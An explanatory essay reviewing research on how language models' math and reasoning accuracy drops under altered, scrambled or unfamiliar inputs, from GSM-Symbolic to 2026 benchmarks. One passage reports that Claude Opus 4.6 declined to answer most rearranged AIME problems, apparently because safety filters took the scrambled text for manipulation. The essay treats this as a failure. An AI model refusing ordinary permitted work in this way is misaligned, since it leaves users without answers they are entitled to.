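GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models.

Changing the names and numbers in test questions had little effect on the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Some smaller models lost more, such as Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Its score also varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of new questions, although every set required the same reasoning. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

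The researchers then made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. They added a price cut after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24, and then a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings it to $18. With two additions like these, the small model Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while that of OpenAI's o1-preview stayed at about 94%. The small model's drop is poor evidence of brittleness, because any solver has more chances to make a mistake on a problem with more steps.

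In the best-known alteration, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to math word problems. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original questions to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 96.0% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 85.0% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Giving Llama 3 8B eight worked examples that each contained an irrelevant clause did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

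### How much of the drop is real

The smaller drops may be mostly chance. With only 100 original questions, a model whose true accuracy is 95% will typically score about 2 points above or below that, so o1-preview's 3.3-point drop on new names and numbers is weak evidence of a real decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models, but they treated the score on the originals as exact. In an appendix, they accept that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of critics who treat that score as a sample too. Most models did better on the originals, but this doesn't rule out chance either, because they all took the same 100 questions. If those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have benefited.

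Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the study on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by template. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and after controlling for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. When the models wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to a computer, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the change except patterns learned in training.

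A non-significant drop can still be real, because 100 templates are too few to detect small effects. Długosz and colleagues also did not test the irrelevant clauses, where the drops of 19 to 67 points are far too large to be chance.

Ambiguous wording is a more serious worry for those clauses. One question is how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, given their prices and the buyer's plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people would probably do the same, because they would assume the donation was mentioned for a reason. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the errors on the kiwi question and on one in which a customer pays today's prices but o1-preview applied last year's lower ones. Without human scores on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

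Models may also have memorised the original questions, which are widely available online. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to check for this. A model that has memorised an answer should tend to repeat it after an edit that changes the question's meaning, and may fail when the question is only rephrased. Memorisation could explain lower accuracy on questions with new numbers, but not most of the drop caused by irrelevant clauses, because GPT-4o scored 94.9% on new versions without such a clause and 63.1% on new versions with one. The models may have learned a habit, such as subtracting whenever a story mentions a smaller group.

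### Arithmetic in base 9

Another approach changes the rules of a whole task. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10, and 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 such tasks, including judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped and running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

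GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 all did substantially worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the task. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

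Familiarity fits the results better than added difficulty does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may be harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and a musician may have to recall a melody in its usual key before moving it to another. But every model did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. If extra digits were the main problem, base 16 should have had the worst results of the four.

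Accuracy under the changed rules was still mostly above chance, and models that were better at the ordinary task were usually better at the changed one too. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the difference between reasoning and recitation as a matter of degree. They suspect that people would also make mistakes in base 9 under time pressure but would get the right answer given enough time, though they did not test this.

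### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected language models to do better on tasks that are common on the web than on rare versions that are no harder, because the models learn by predicting web text. One task was to form a word from the first letter of each word in a list. GPT-4 got 76% of these right, but 3% when it had to use the second letters instead.

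Their best evidence comes from ciphers that shift every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences shifted by one place and 76% of those shifted by three, the shift Julius Caesar used, but only 2% of those shifted by two. Difficulty does not explain this result, because a shift of two can't be harder than both one and three. Trouble with individual letters doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a thousand test words.

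Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. On one cipher, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

A year later the same researchers tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. On the acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. They warned that scores this close to 100% could hide a remaining difference, and one did appear on harder lists in which every word began with the letter *i*. The model sorted these into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order.

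Training in reasoning nearly closed one gap on the original tests, but it did not narrow the gap between likely and unlikely answers. On ciphers, o1-preview scored 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the difference is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

### Drops by model generation

Results for models from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from newer tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. It changes the text of the problems in 13 ways but keeps the mathematics the same. In one version, the words appear in reverse order. In another, the words of two problems alternate, and the model has to solve only the first. Nearly every prompt explains how to recover the original text.

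The table puts these results beside the older ones. For the AIME problems, the drop is the average over all 13 alterations.

| Alteration | Model | Year | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms from second letters | GPT-4 | 2023 | 76% | 3% | 73 points |
| Acronyms from second letters | o1-preview | 2024 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| New names and numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 points |
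| New names and numbers | GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 points |
| New names and numbers | o1-preview | 2024 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Irrelevant clause | Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 87.0% | 22.3% | 64.7 points |
| Irrelevant clause | GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.0% | 63.1% | 31.9 points |
| Irrelevant clause | o1-preview | 2024 | 96.0% | 77.4% | 18.6 points |
| Rearranged AIME text | Qwen3 30B | 2025 | – | – | 47% |
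| Rearranged AIME text | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | – | – | 3% |
| Rearranged AIME text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | – | – | 8% |
| Rearranged AIME text | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | – | 52%, mostly refusals |

The rows don't form a single series because the alterations differ. Still, the strongest models of early 2026 lost little accuracy on a test that looks much more adversarial than one that adds an irrelevant detail about a few small kiwis. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

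Claude is the exception, and it failed mostly by declining to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Such a refusal isn't a failure of reasoning, but it is no more useful than a wrong answer to someone who wants the right one. It is still a failure on unfamiliar input, though of a kind the critics did not have in mind.

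The smaller open models handled substituted words fairly well but did badly when the alteration broke words into separate letters, and Qwen3 scored 0% on some of those versions. Even Gemini scored only 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down a grid, compared with 99% when it ran back and forth.

Decoding the text is a laborious extra task, although Golikov and colleagues describe it as trivial for a person with pen and paper. The large drops therefore reflect both brittleness and added difficulty. The models also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and an answer cut off by that limit counted as wrong. The small drops are easier to interpret, because a model must both decode the text and solve the problem to answer correctly.

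In a separate experiment, the researchers put several unaltered problems into one prompt. Working through the earlier problems made every open model less accurate on the last one, at all sizes from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes closest to updating the earlier results on irrelevant information. It applies several kinds of alteration, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic used. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the prompt contained distracting material. The stronger models also handled most changes in format and wording. The large drops reported in 2024 therefore apply to the models of that time, and to small models in particular.

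### Small models trained from scratch

None of these studies could control what the models had learned in training. To do so, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, only on strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the models learned to write the intermediate result before the answer, imitating the step-by-step reasoning of larger models.

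| Test problems | Entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One operation missing from training | 0% |
| Only operations missing from training | 0% |

The second row shows the most damaging result. The models were trained on shift-then-shift, shift-then-move and move-then-shift, then tested on move-then-move. They wrote the reasoning steps correctly but got almost every final answer wrong. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, regardless of model size.

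The last two rows are less troubling than they look, because a model that has never encountered an operation cannot know what the operation's name means, however much it understands.

The main objection is that such models may not represent large ones. They learned from three combinations of two operations, while a commercial model has learned from a huge range of procedures and may have learned the general skill of applying one operation after another. Marcus's networks, trained only on even numbers, had the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the richness of natural language. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles and saw similar trends. This partly answers the objection, but both models are small by current standards, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself reduce robustness, as it did with CLIP.

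They prove an upper bound on test error that grows with the total variation distance between the training and test data. Like older bounds of this kind, it permits failure on distant data but doesn't predict it. Once the distance reaches one half, the bound permits any error.

The models also quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when it made up only about 0.015% of their fine-tuning data, which supports the coverage version of the brittleness prediction. Fine-tuned language models had similarly learned from a few hundred counterexamples not to rely on the word-overlap shortcut.

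### Changes in what users ask

Altered questions are artificial, but real use also produces distribution shifts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They divided the English requests by date, by place, and by type of user (how early people started and how often they wrote).

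Their main measure of shift, MAUVE, converts each prompt into a vector, groups similar vectors, and compares how two sets of prompts are spread over the groups. A score near 1 means the sets are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

To measure the effect on performance, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on prompts of a different kind from those in the test and the other, the "oracle", on prompts of the same kind. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better response. The table shows the first copy's results, averaged over three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

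| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss of 73% in the study's abstract is the share of contests lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose nearly every contest by a small margin and still be usable.

Over time the disadvantage was modest, though both the shift and the loss rate grew as the training prompts became more out of date. Oddly, prompts differed least between types of user, yet the model lost about twice as often there as over time. This may be partly because, in the comparison over time, some of the oracle's training data came from the same earlier months as its rival's, whereas in the other two comparisons the two models were trained on data from entirely separate groups. Language may also have contributed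 to the differences between places, since one of the study's examples from Paris is in French, despite the restriction to English.

Doubling the model's size did not reduce how often it lost to the oracle, which was trained on matching data. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters lost 44% of contests when the data shifted over time and 88% when it shifted between types of user, and the version with 14 billion lost 45% and 89%. Because the oracle was also larger, the comparison shows only that matching training data remained just as valuable for the larger model. The larger model may still have responded better to unfamiliar prompts than the smaller one.
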